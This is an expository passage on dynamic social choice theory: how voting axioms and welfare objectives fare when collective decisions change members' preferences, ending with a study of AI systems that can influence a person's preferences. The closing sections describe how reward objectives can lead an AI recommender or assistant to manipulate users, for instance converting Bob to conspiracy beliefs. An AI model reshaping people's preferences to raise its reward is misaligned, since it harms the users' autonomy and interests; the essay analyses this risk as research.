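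If every member instead moved the winner to the top as soon as it won, A would be worth 48 and B 47, and plurality would be the optimal rule. The rankings, the reward and the discount factor are unchanged, so the choice between Borda and plurality depends only on how members react to a decision.

Boutilier and Procaccia accept the possible criticism that the theorem holds only for the transitions they construct in the proof, and they call their results "a proof of concept". They also doubt that an organisation could always obtain its members' real transition models. Extending the theorem to Condorcet winners would be hard, because whether an alternative is a Condorcet winner cannot be checked one member at a time.

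The formula for p is also odd because it contains γ, so the members' readiness to change their minds has to match the planner's patience. Suppose the five members keep the probabilities 0.444 and 0.167, but the planner is less patient, with γ = ½. Choosing A every time is now worth about 6.6 and choosing B about 5.8, so the Borda count is no longer optimal for the same people. The theorem is more useful for showing what one would have to believe about the members for Borda to be the best long-run rule than as a reason to adopt it.

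### Axioms for the reward

Kulkarni and Neth try to derive the objective from axioms. Parkes and Procaccia apply axioms to the policy, whereas Kulkarni and Neth apply them to the reward. A profile in their version of the model gives each member's utility for every alternative. Write R(U, x) for the reward for choosing x in profile U. In each profile, these rewards rank the alternatives from best to worst. Kulkarni and Neth require this ranking to satisfy four axioms. Two of them are the Pareto condition (x ranks above y if every member prefers it) and independence of irrelevant alternatives, both as in Arrow's theorem but with utilities in place of rankings. The other two are:

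- *Functional anonymity*: the ranking stays the same if members exchange utilities.
- *CUC-invariance* (CUC stands for cardinal unit comparability): the ranking stays the same if a constant is added to all of one member's utilities, possibly a different constant for each member, or if everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same positive number.

CUC-invariance lets the planner compare members' gains and losses in utility, but not their levels of utility. She may conclude that Ann gains more from having x instead of y than Ben loses, because added constants cancel out of such differences. But adding a constant to Ben's utilities could change whether Ann is better off than he is, so the planner may not use that comparison. This excludes a planner who always favours the worst-off member.

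In 1977 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that a complete and transitive ranking that is defined for all profiles and meets these conditions must rank alternatives by total utility. Rewards are numbers, so the ranking they produce is automatically complete and transitive. Kulkarni and Neth conclude that a reward satisfies the four axioms if and only if, in every profile U,

R(U, x) ≥ R(U, y) exactly when Σ Uᵢ(x) ≥ Σ Uᵢ(y)

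where the sums run over all members. They add that this is equivalent to the reward being *quasi-utilitarian*, which means that

R(U, x) = f(Σ Uᵢ(x))

for some strictly increasing function f, the same one in all profiles. If the planner also values policies by the Bellman equation, she maximises the expected discounted sum of f(total utility) over all periods. Kulkarni and Neth propose this as a reasonable long-run criterion for groups whose preferences change, and state that a policy is optimal exactly when it meets the criterion.

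### Where the derivation breaks

The four axioms do not imply a single function f. Some of them link different profiles, but only by requiring that alternatives rank the same way in both. None restricts the size of the reward in one profile relative to its size in another. A planner could therefore multiply total utility by a positive number that differs from profile to profile and use the result as her reward. This leaves the ranking within each profile unchanged, so all four axioms still hold.

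This can change the best policy. Suppose Ann and Ben start in profile U, and choosing y moves them permanently to profile W:

| Profile | Choice | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Total | Next profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | x | 6 | 4 | 10 | U |
| U | y | 4 | 6 | 10 | W |
| W | x | 5 | 5 | 10 | W |
| W | y | 8 | 6 | 14 | W |

If γ = ½ and the reward is total utility, choosing x forever is worth 20, while choosing y forever is worth 10 + 14 = 24. A quasi-utilitarian planner picks y in profile U for any f, because both choices earn f(10) now and only y leads to f(14) later.

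If the reward is halved in W and unchanged in every other profile, choosing y forever is worth only 10 + 7 = 17, so the planner stays in U and chooses x. Her reward satisfies all four axioms, but her policy is not optimal for any quasi-utilitarian planner. Kulkarni and Neth's theorem about long-run policies is therefore false as stated.

The problem enters in the appendix. The appendix proves that, within any one profile, a reward satisfying the axioms ranks alternatives by total utility, and that any reward which does this satisfies each axiom. Neither proof compares rewards from different profiles. The proof of the theorem about policies then uses a single f for all profiles, but the axioms establish only that each profile has its own increasing function of total utility.

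Even functional anonymity allows the planner to treat people unequally over time. For example, the planner could add 100 points to the reward for every choice in any profile where Ann prefers x to y. Within each profile, the planner would still rank the alternatives by total utility and treat Ann and Ben alike. But the planner would have a strong reason to keep Ann preferring x to y, and no such reason to care what Ben prefers.

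An extra axiom could close the gap by requiring the reward for x in one profile to be at least the reward for y in another exactly when x's total utility is at least as high. A single f would then follow. But this fits poorly with the reasoning behind CUC-invariance. Under CUC-invariance, subtracting 10 from both of Ann's utilities in W doesn't change how the alternatives rank there. Yet it lowers the total for y in W from 14 to 4, so choosing y forever is worth 10 + 4 = 14, and the planner stays in U. If utilities have no natural zero, the best policy then depends on an arbitrary choice of Ann's zero after her preferences changed.

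If a planner maximises total utility, shifting Ann's utilities by the same amount in every profile doesn't affect the ranking of policies, since every policy's total changes equally. Shifts that differ between profiles can change the ranking. To rule them out, the planner needs some reason to believe that an 8 from Ann after the change means as much as an 8 from her before it.

Even with a single f, its shape can affect the decision. The axioms allow a planner to add up either totals or their logarithms. Suppose choosing y in profile U gives a total of 7 instead of 10. A planner who adds up totals still moves to W, because 7 + 14 is more than 10 + 10, but one who adds up logarithms stays, because 7 × 14 is less than 10 × 10.

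### Comparing welfare across profiles

In the static theory, the planner never has to compare rewards across profiles. The group has only one profile, she picks the best alternative in it, and multiplying all the rewards by ten makes no difference. In a social choice MDP, her decision helps determine which profile comes next, so she has to judge how good it would be for people to have one set of preferences instead of another. Kulkarni and Neth argue that she should sometimes choose an alternative that everyone currently likes less, but their argument also depends on comparing today's loss with gains that people will feel under different preferences.

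Rewards based on rankings have the same problem. Counting first places gives 1 point whenever a member gets her current favourite, so satisfying her old preference and satisfying her new one are equally good by definition. The planner also gets full credit for agreement that she produced herself.

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* notes that acting in a society's future interests becomes "ill-defined if these interests evolve with time". To avoid this problem, it assumes that each person's utility for every state of society stays fixed, and that a given level of utility means the same at all times. Its guarantees therefore don't apply to people whose preferences change.

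In *Universal Social Orderings*, the economists Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2009) rank pairs, each consisting of an allocation of goods and a preference profile. Such an ordering can compare allocations under different preferences, so it can evaluate a policy that changes what people want. Kulkarni and Neth's axioms lack this kind of comparison. But an ordering is not enough for an MDP, because a planner who adds up rewards has to know how much better one pair is than another.

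Von Weizsäcker (2013) reaches a more optimistic result in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*. He considers sequences of changes in which each step is an improvement by the preferences people hold when they take it. Such a sequence might run in a circle, if people at A want B, people at B want C, and people at C want A. No measure of welfare could then rise at every step. Von Weizsäcker proves that, under some technical conditions, circles cannot occur if preferences are *adaptive*, which for him means that people lean towards whatever they have become used to. A fixed measure then exists that is higher for y than for x whenever a series of improvements leads from x to y. This measure also gives only an order, so any increasing transformation of it would do as well, and the example with logarithms shows that such a transformation can change the planner's decision.

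Uncertainty makes the problem harder. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025), in *Universal social welfare orderings and risk*, study policies that make it uncertain what people will receive, whether they will exist and what they will prefer. They start from the observation that no ordering can combine minimal fairness, rational choice by society and respect for the preferences people have before the risk resolves. One solution is to drop the last requirement and judge outcomes only after the risk resolves. Members of MoveOn exist whatever their organisation decides, so the impossibility may not fully apply to them. But their future preferences are uncertain in every period of a social choice MDP, and the planner averages over them each time she applies the Bellman equation.

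### One discount factor for everyone

All these objectives use a single discount factor, although members may differ in how patient they are. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, show what happens when they do. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they renovate, each pays $1 million once and earns $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their formula gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

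| Years before renovating | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to renovate the hotel at once and Bob never wants to. The sum is highest if they wait exactly two years, even though the hotel is in the same state throughout those years and both owners always receive the same income. The best choice changes because Bob's weight in the sum halves relative to Alice's every year, so the planner gradually comes to act mainly for Alice.

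A deterministic memoryless policy, which depends only on the current state, must renovate immediately or never, and yields at most 13.5. The best policy also depends on how many years have passed. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a computer can find such a policy in polynomial time if the discount factors are not too close together. Deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists.

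*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) cites a related argument by Pitis (2023) that a reward combining the preferences of people with different discount factors must in general depend on the whole history. In a group like MoveOn, members could hold the same rankings in two different years and the planner might rightly choose different causes, in which case her policy would not be a social choice function.

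## Which voting axioms survive

Social choice theorists defend most of their axioms by imagining a single vote. When the result also affects what members want at the next vote, some of these defences fail. A few axioms even rule out choices that a planner who gives every member equal weight would make.

### Pareto optimality

Suppose every member of a group gets a utility of 1 from x and 0 from y. If x wins, nobody changes. If y wins, the members acquire new preferences, under which the planner can give each of them 3 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two plans are worth the following to each member:

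- x forever: 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10
- y first: 0 + 0.9 × 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 27

Pareto optimality forbids y, so the group stays at 10. Unanimity, Condorcet consistency and Smith consistency also forbid y, because everyone ranks x first. Choosing y first is better whenever the discount factor is above 1/3, so the conflict arises even if the planner isn't very patient. The conflict disappears if change is exogenous, because a planner who adds up utilities then never has a reason to pick something that everyone likes less.

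Parkes and Procaccia call it self-evident that the axiom is desirable in a dynamic setting. They write that MoveOn's members "would be outraged" if they all preferred one cause and the organisation backed another. They also say that scientists who share computing resources need a motive to stay in the collaboration. This strengthens their case, because members who leave in anger never receive their 3 points, a risk the model leaves out by keeping the membership fixed.

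Kulkarni and Neth apply the axiom to the reward but not to the policy. In the example, x must earn a higher reward than y in the present profile, but the planner may choose y because of its effect on later profiles. They accept that Pareto optimality at every step might be compelling in some settings, such as sequential voting, but not when the aim is long-run welfare.

However, indoctrination can produce the same numbers. Suppose y is a month of dull lessons in reading music, after which a choir's members enjoy singing much more. Or suppose y is a month of propaganda, after which they enjoy whatever their leader chooses. Both give 0 now and 3 later, so Kulkarni and Neth's criterion recommends both.

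The members' original utilities don't separate the two cases either, because Pareto optimality under those utilities rules out the music lessons along with the propaganda. If the members later get 3 from x, choosing y once and then x forever is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 by their original utilities, less than 10. If they come to enjoy y itself, choosing y forever is worth 0 by the same measure.

Pareto optimality is more convincing when members' rankings are informed and take later effects into account than when they reflect only momentary enjoyment. A singer who ranks the lessons last for enjoyment this month may still want to take them. If the planner asked for rankings that included later effects, singers who want the lessons would rank y first, and Pareto optimality would allow y. If members know exactly what the propaganda would do to them and still rank it last, the planner has a much weaker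 excuse for overruling them. Parkes and Procaccia don't specify which kind of ranking they mean. Kulkarni and Neth need momentary utilities, because the Bellman equation adds the later ones separately and would otherwise count them twice.

### A stubborn voter

Suppose three voters choose repeatedly between x and y. Voters 1 and 2 come to prefer whichever alternative wins, while voter 3 never changes his mind. The planner gets one point for each voter whose first choice wins, so her reward treats everyone equally.

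If voters 1 and 2 prefer x and voter 3 prefers y, choosing x forever gives 2 points per period. Choosing y gives 1 point now, but voters 1 and 2 then come round, and y gives 3 points in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

- x forever: 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20
- y forever: 1 + 0.9 × 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 28

For a general discount factor γ, the values are 2 / (1 − γ) and (1 + 2γ) / (1 − γ), so y is better whenever γ is above 1/2. In every other profile, at least one other voter already agrees with voter 3, so his favourite gives more points now and later. When γ is above 1/2, the best policy therefore picks voter 3's favourite in all eight profiles, which makes him a dictator. When γ is below 1/2, majority rule is best.

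This policy violates Condorcet consistency, because a majority of two loses to one. It also violates anonymity. In the profile xxy, where only voter 3 prefers y, y wins. If voters 1 and 3 exchange rankings, the profile becomes yxx and x wins. Yet the policy is Pareto optimal, neutral and monotonic. The unequal treatment of voters comes entirely from how they react to decisions. Since voter 3 will never adopt the others' preference, the planner gets everyone to agree by leading the others to adopt his.

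Parkes and Procaccia prove that if a policy treats voters of the same type alike, a dictator must be the only voter of his type, as voter 3 is. If a second stubborn voter joins, neither stubborn voter can be a dictator, because the planner follows voters 1 and 2 when the stubborn voters disagree. The stubborn voters still always win when they agree.

More generally, a bloc of s stubborn voters who agree defeats f persuadable voters whenever s is greater than (1 − γ) × f, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, one stubborn voter defeats up to nine persuadable ones, and two defeat up to nineteen. In an organisation the size of MoveOn, such a bloc with 10% of the members could decide everything, though no single member of it would be a dictator.

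Imposing nondictatorship doesn't help even in the group of three. Voter 3 always prefers y, so the profiles in which he prefers x never occur. The planner can satisfy the axiom by choosing y in one of those profiles, without affecting any actual decision.

With two alternatives, an anonymous rule can depend only on how many voters prefer each. The table compares three policies at a discount factor of 0.9, and the last column gives the average over all eight starting profiles.

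| Policy | Voter 3 disagrees with the others | Voter 1 or 2 disagrees with the others | All agree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow voter 3 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Follow the minority | 28 | 26.2 | 30 | 27.6 |
| Follow the majority | 20 | 29 | 30 | 27 |

Following the minority means choosing the lone dissenter's favourite, or the unanimous favourite if nobody dissents. This rule has the highest average of any anonymous rule. If the dissenter is voter 3, choosing his favourite brings everyone into agreement immediately. If it is voter 1 or 2, the mistake lasts only one period, because voter 3 then becomes the lone dissenter and gets his favourite.

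However, this rule violates monotonicity. In the profile xxy, y wins with one supporter, but if voter 1 switches to y, x wins. With three voters and two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic, so a group that insists on all three axioms gets the lowest average in the table.

### Neutrality, monotonicity and independence

Neutrality fails when one alternative is more persuasive than another. Suppose all three voters prefer y after it wins, but a win for x changes nobody's preferences. The planner again counts first choices with a discount factor of 0.9. If only one voter initially prefers y, choosing y forever is worth 28 and choosing x forever is worth 20, so y wins. Neutrality requires x to win if x and y trade places in every voter's ranking. But y then has two supporters and wins again. x wins only when all three voters initially prefer it.

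A defender of neutrality could reply that the axiom rightly prevents a cause from winning because it is good at making converts. But x and y now differ in their effects on the voters as well as in their names. If we exchange both these effects and their places in the rankings, the winner changes accordingly, apart from ties. Anonymity also survives in this weaker form. When two members exchange both their rankings and their transition models, the best policy can keep the same winner if the reward is anonymous. Members of the same type already have identical transition models, so for them this amounts to exchanging rankings.

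The best policy can violate monotonicity even if nobody imposes anonymity. Suppose a group has two voters and three alternatives, and the planner counts first choices. Voter 2 always ranks y first. Voter 1 ranks x first and reacts as follows:

- If she ranks y last and y wins, she ranks y first from then on. If x wins, she doesn't change.
- If she ranks y second and y wins, she doesn't change. If x wins, she moves y to last place.

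With a discount factor of 0.9, y is the best choice when voter 1 ranks it last (19 against 18.1 for x), but x is the best choice when she ranks y second (18.1 against about 17.3 for y). Moving y up in her ranking therefore makes it lose. Voter 1 is unusual, but Parkes and Procaccia place no conditions on transition models that would exclude her. They also require monotonicity even in profiles that never occur, so a policy can fail the axiom without any member seeing a violation.

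Independence of irrelevant alternatives can hold for the reward in each period and still fail for the planner's long-run ranking. Suppose that all members get 1 from x and 0 from y, and consider two possible profiles:

- In the first, they get 2 from a third alternative, z, and choosing y once permanently raises this to 4.
- In the second, they get 0 from z, and choosing y changes nothing.

No other choice changes anyone's preferences. In the first profile, choosing y and then z forever is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 to each member, while choosing x and then z forever is worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so the planner ranks y above x. In the second profile, she ranks x above y, because x forever is worth 10 and choosing y first is worth only 9. The members feel the same about x and y in both profiles, but the change in their opinion of z reverses the planner's ranking. The reversal is reasonable because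 z may win next month even if it doesn't win today.

### Honest reporting

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which led Parkes and Procaccia to leave honest reporting out of their model, applies only to rules with at least three possible winners. When a group chooses once between two alternatives by majority vote, nobody gains by voting for the one she likes less. This guarantee no longer holds if the result affects how other people vote later.

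Suppose three voters choose between x and y by majority every month. Voter 1 always prefers x, voter 3 always prefers y, and voter 2 mildly prefers x at first. If x wins the first vote, voter 2 is disappointed and prefers y from then on. If y wins it, she is appalled and permanently supports x. So if voter 1 votes honestly, x wins once and then loses forever. If voter 1 votes for y in the first month, y wins once and x wins from then on. If voter 1 gets one point each time x wins and has a discount factor of 0.9, she gets a total of 1 from voting honestly and 9 from the false vote. She gains by changing voter 2's later preferences, which she could not do if there were only one vote.

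A false report can also mislead the planner about how people react. If she estimates transition models from past votes, a persuadable member can pretend to be stubborn by voting the same way every month. In the stubborn-voter example, the planner would then have a reason to follow him.

### Time consistency

A planner who decides repeatedly should ideally make plans today that they will still want to follow tomorrow. This requirement, called time consistency, has no counterpart in a theory of single votes. Jackson and Yariv (2011) show in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that it is hard to satisfy if group members differ in patience, even if their preferences never change.

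In their example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. Everything they choose gives both of them the same utility when it arrives, and they maximise the sum of their discounted utilities. They first compare 10 units today with 15 tomorrow:

- 10 today: 10 + 10 = 20
- 15 tomorrow: 15 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.8 = 19.5

They take the 10. Now suppose they have the same choice one day later and plan for it today:

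- 10 tomorrow: 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.8 = 13
- 15 the day after: 15 × 0.25 + 15 × 0.64 = 13.35

They plan to wait for the 15, but when tomorrow comes they face the original comparison and take the 10 after all.

Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem extends beyond sums. Suppose a group ranks sequences of outcomes by a smooth collective utility function that is time consistent and respects every unanimous preference. The group's discount factor must then equal that of one of its members. If no two members have the same discount factor, that member's preferences determine the whole ranking.

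An example with three periods, three sequences and three voters shows why the group can't simply use an average discount factor. The voters' discount factors are 0, ½ and 1. The theorem assumes discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, but the extreme values keep the arithmetic simple.

| Utility in each period | Discount factor 0 | Discount factor ½ | Discount factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
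| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The first and third voters both prefer B to A. If they are the whole group, a planner who uses the average discount factor of ½ prefers A and so overrules a unanimous preference. If all three vote, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each by two to one, so the middle voter's preferences don't determine the result. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), reports that decisions made by non-dictatorial voting methods are intransitive.

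Jackson and Yariv also asked laboratory subjects to choose for other people whose discount factors differed. Three quarters of the subjects favoured the present in the way Constantine and Patience do, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. Tokens of different colours stood for different dates, so nobody had to wait. The experiment therefore shows how people combine discount factors they are given, but not how real groups plan.

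Millner and Heal (2016) object in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that Jackson and Yariv's definition combines time consistency with *time invariance*, which requires the planner to rank future sequences the same way on every date. A planner who gives up time invariance can be time consistent without adopting one member's preferences. To do so, she multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every day. After one day, the weights of Constantine and Patience are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8. The planner then compares 13 with 13.35, as she did when she made the plan, so she still waits for the 15.

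The drawback is that Constantine soon has almost no influence. After ten days his weight is less than 1% of the total. The impatient hotel owner in Bahmani and colleagues' example loses influence in the same way. Millner and Heal defend such weights with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A time-consistent planner gives each of them half and never returns. A time-invariant planner comes back ten years later, finds that the impatient Ada has spent more of her share, and so has a reason to take money from Bertha. Taking it seems unfair to Bertha, since both twins got what they wanted.

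Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible when different people decide at different dates, as successive generations do. A group whose preferences have changed falls between that case and one where the same people decide with unchanged preferences. If Ada at 70 regrets how she lived at 60, the original division is harder to defend.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, finds the same conflict in MDPs. In his example, an agent can work or play each day. Play gives 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The plans have these values:

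- play forever: 1.00
- work forever: 3.00
- play today, then work forever: 3.20
- play for two days, then work forever: 3.18

The agent's best plan is to play for exactly one day. But the choice looks the same the next morning, so the agent plays again and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that if individuals' discount factors can differ, no way of combining their preferences meets three conditions in every case: the axioms of expected utility, time consistency, and indifference between any two plans whenever every individual is indifferent. He resolves this by letting the agent's reward depend on past play. Parkes and Procaccia's planner avoids the conflict because she uses one discount factor for everyone. Jackson and Yariv confirm that if all members share a discount factor, averaging their utilities in each period is time consistent, respects unanimity and has no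 dictator.

### Applying axioms to whole policies

A group could vote on complete policies instead of requiring axioms to hold at each step. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) develops this idea for an MDP in which each person has a separate reward function and prefers the policy that gives her the highest long-run return. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy gives everyone at least as much return and someone more.

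The planner could add up the returns, but then doubling one person's reward function could change the result, even though that person would still rank the policies the same way. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use voting rules that depend only on rankings. These rules are difficult to apply because there are so many policies to rank. With two alternatives and ten states, there are 2^10 = 1,024 deterministic policies, and each further state doubles the number.

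To solve this, they describe each policy, including those that choose at random, by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible descriptions form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. Each person's ranking of a policy is the fraction of the solid's volume occupied by policies she likes less. A Borda winner, for example, is a policy with the highest total of these fractions. This makes voting rules usable, but the axioms that Parkes and Procaccia study are not well defined for policies that choose at random.

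One fairness condition in this setting is the *proportional veto core*. It requires, for example, that no group of 60% of the people all prefer the same 40% of policies (or slightly more) to the chosen one. Another is *quantile fairness*, which requires everyone to like the chosen policy at least as much as a fraction q of all policies. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always meets this condition with q equal to 1/e, or about 37%. The policy at the solid's centre of gravity does so, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least this fraction of the volume on each side.

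They also claim that no higher guarantee is possible, and illustrate this with people who each want a different action. The example should instead have each person want to avoid a different action. If three people each want a different cause, choosing each cause a third of the time gives everyone a satisfaction level of 5/9, above the guarantee of 4/9 for this case. If each person wants to avoid a different cause, no policy gives everyone more than 4/9. As the number of people and causes grows, this limit falls towards 1/e.

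Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules on a simulated problem in which ten people cared about different warehouses and an inspector could visit only one warehouse at a time. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. Choosing the policy with the highest possible q gave an index of 0.06, against 0.20 for maximising the sum of returns. The comparison favours their method, because they drew the scale of each person's rewards at random, and a sum gives more weight to people with larger numbers. Their rules took less than ten minutes to run on 243 states, after up to two hours of sampling policies. They say that problems with more than thousands of people, states and actions need better algorithms, so most social choice MDPs are too large for current ones. They also conjecture that a version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem holds in their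 framework, but they hope that manipulation would be difficult if the planner inferred people's rewards from their behaviour.

Each person's reward function is fixed, but it can represent changing preferences if the state is a preference profile and the reward is the person's utility in that profile. With rewards defined this way, choosing y first in the example at the start of this section gives every member 27, while choosing x forever gives them 10. Pareto optimality for whole policies therefore rules out choosing x forever, whereas Pareto optimality at each step requires it.

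The planner could instead always use each member's original utilities as her reward. Choosing y first is then worth at most 9, and Pareto optimality for whole policies excludes it. The same axiom therefore gives different results depending on whether the planner uses the members' old or new utilities.

The stubborn voter raises the same issue. If y always wins, voters 1 and 2 get 0 points in the first period and 1 in every later period, so each gets 9 and voter 3 gets 10. If x always wins, voters 1 and 2 get 10 each and voter 3 gets 0. By this count, letting voter 3 dictate treats the three almost equally. But by their original preferences, voters 1 and 2 get 0 each when y always wins.

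Using rankings instead of utilities doesn't avoid the problem, because a member's ranking of policies still depends on how her welfare before the change compares with her welfare after it.

| Axiom | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality at each step | Disputed | It can block changes that everyone later welcomes, but it also blocks indoctrination |
| Unanimity, Condorcet and Smith consistency | Disputed | They exclude the same changes when everyone ranks the same alternative first |
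| Pareto optimality for whole policies | Survives, but incomplete | The result depends on which utilities the planner uses |
| Anonymity | Survives in a weaker form | Members may react differently to decisions, so exchanging their rankings alone can change the best choice |
| Nondictatorship | Survives, but excludes little | A stubborn bloc can rule, and a policy can satisfy the axiom in profiles that never occur |
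| Ontoness | Survives, but excludes little | A policy can satisfy it in profiles that never occur |
| Neutrality | Survives in a weaker form | Some alternatives are more persuasive than others |
| Monotonicity | Can fail | Extra support for an alternative can change how voters react if it wins |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Survives for the reward in each period only | An alternative that loses today may win later |
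| Strategyproofness | Fails even with two alternatives | A false vote can change what other people want |
| Time consistency | Survives with a common discount factor | If patience differs, the planner needs a dictator or weights that change over time |

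## Whose preferences should judge a change in preferences

If a decision changes what people want, they may rate it differently before and after. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which an AI system can influence one person's preferences.

They define a *dynamic-reward MDP* (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

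- a set of states S, describing the outside world;
- a set Θ of cognitive states the person may be in, covering everything that affects his judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods;
- a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the chance that action a moves the world to s′ and the person to θ′;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ in Θ.

A social choice MDP also records preferences in the state, but it attaches only one reward to each action in each profile. In a DR-MDP, every version of the person can rate every action, including those taken while he has a different outlook. Carroll and colleagues add up rewards over a fixed number of periods, H, without discounting. A policy is *optimal with respect to θ* if it has the highest expected total according to R_θ. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the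 person could reach.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which make him a believer or keep him one. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural outlook. His ratings are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Over three periods, never showing the theories scores 30 by natural Bob's ratings and −300 by influenced Bob's. Always showing them scores −300 by natural Bob's ratings and 300 by influenced Bob's. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

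Most people will side with natural Bob. But Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want the nudge, but energised Diana thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. A rule that uses only the numbers must either protect Bob and leave Diana on the couch, or nudge Diana and convert Bob. One could reply that the model is incomplete and should also record, for instance, whether the influence relies on deceit. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that anyone could get all the relevant facts from people as ratings.

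### Eight objectives

To get a single best policy, the designer has to decide whose ratings count in each period. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man called Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would come to dislike the life. His AI assistant can encourage him or leave him alone.

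| Objective | Who judges each period | Best policy for Bob, starting from his natural outlook | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as he is in that period | Show the theories | Leave him alone |
| Final | The person as he is at the end | Show the theories | Encourage him, but stop in the last period |
| Initial | The person as he is at the start | Do nothing | Encourage him |
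| Natural-shift | The person as he would have been by then without the system | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time | The person as he is, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Do nothing | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The person as he is, counting only the present period | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Privileged | One chosen version of the person | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
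| Pareto against inaction | Every version, each with a veto | Do nothing | Leave him alone |

*Real-time reward* judges each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. Parkes and Procaccia's planner uses it when she counts first places, and Kulkarni and Neth's planner uses it when she adds up utilities. The argument for it is that each moment happens to the person as they are then. Over three periods, always showing Bob conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing earns 30. Over two periods, showing them earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the system does nothing.

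Real-time reward can even favour a policy that every version of the person dislikes. Suppose that before being influenced, someone rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and that afterwards he rates them at 25 and 20. Both versions of him prefer inaction, and never influencing him gives a total reward of 15 over three periods. Influencing him twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The case for influencing him depends entirely on comparing ratings between two states of mind, which Kulkarni and Neth's axioms give no way to do.

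Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for a person who can change only once and irreversibly, in a world without chance. If his long-run average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without the change, a real-time planner with a long enough horizon will always change him, because the loss from changing him occurs once and the gain recurs in every later period.

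A defender could say that if Bob's ratings are accurate, he is better off as a believer, and that if natural Bob minded so much, he should have rated the theories far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that this invites both versions to exaggerate. Natural Bob would lower his rating until the influence was no longer worthwhile, influenced Bob would raise his in response, and so on without end. This is a good reason to distrust reported ratings, but one life may in fact still be better for Bob than the other.

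*Final reward* judges choices by the person's final preferences. The rationale is that people usually understand their choices better in hindsight. But the system then gets full credit for changing someone into a person who approves of what it did. Even with only one period, converting Bob scores higher than inaction, because influenced Bob rates being converted at 100, while natural Bob rates inaction at only 10. Derek's assistant pushes him to write poetry until the last period and then stops, so that the Derek who judges at the end is the one who wanted to be a poet.

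Under *initial reward*, the system can't gain by changing the judge, because the judge is fixed at the start. But if Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one, and if he recovers by chance, it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining the system periodically may not end it, because a believer asks for more of the same. A fixed judge doesn't prevent harmful change either. Derek initially wants to be a poet, so the system makes him one, and he then rates his life at −10 in every period.

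Under *natural-shift reward*, the preferences used for judging can change, but only as they would have changed without the system. This avoids locking a teenager into the tastes he has at fifteen. It doesn't help Derek, who would have kept wanting to be a poet, or someone who would have grown bitter if left alone but could have done better with help.

*Constrained real-time reward* uses the person's current ratings but permits only policies under which his preferences develop with the same probabilities as they would if the system did nothing. This excludes manipulation by construction, but it also excludes much of the work of a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which is often meant to change how someone thinks. In most of the examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy.

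With *myopic reward*, the system maximizes only the current period's reward, so it can't plan to raise later rewards by changing people. It may still change them by accident. For example, clickbait earns a higher reward today but erodes a user's trust in later recommendations. A myopic recommender shows clickbait to any user who still trusts its recommendations, whereas a system with a longer horizon would account for the lost trust.

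If one outlook is clearly the right one, as natural Bob's seems to be, the designer can use it to judge every period, an approach called *privileged reward*. Some philosophers have proposed an idealised judge, such as Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who knows everything and is impartial. Nobody can ask such a judge for ratings, so someone has to choose among the outlooks people actually have. Even if they choose the right one, the system may move the person out of it. For example, if ambitious Derek is the judge, the system turns him into the unhappy poet.

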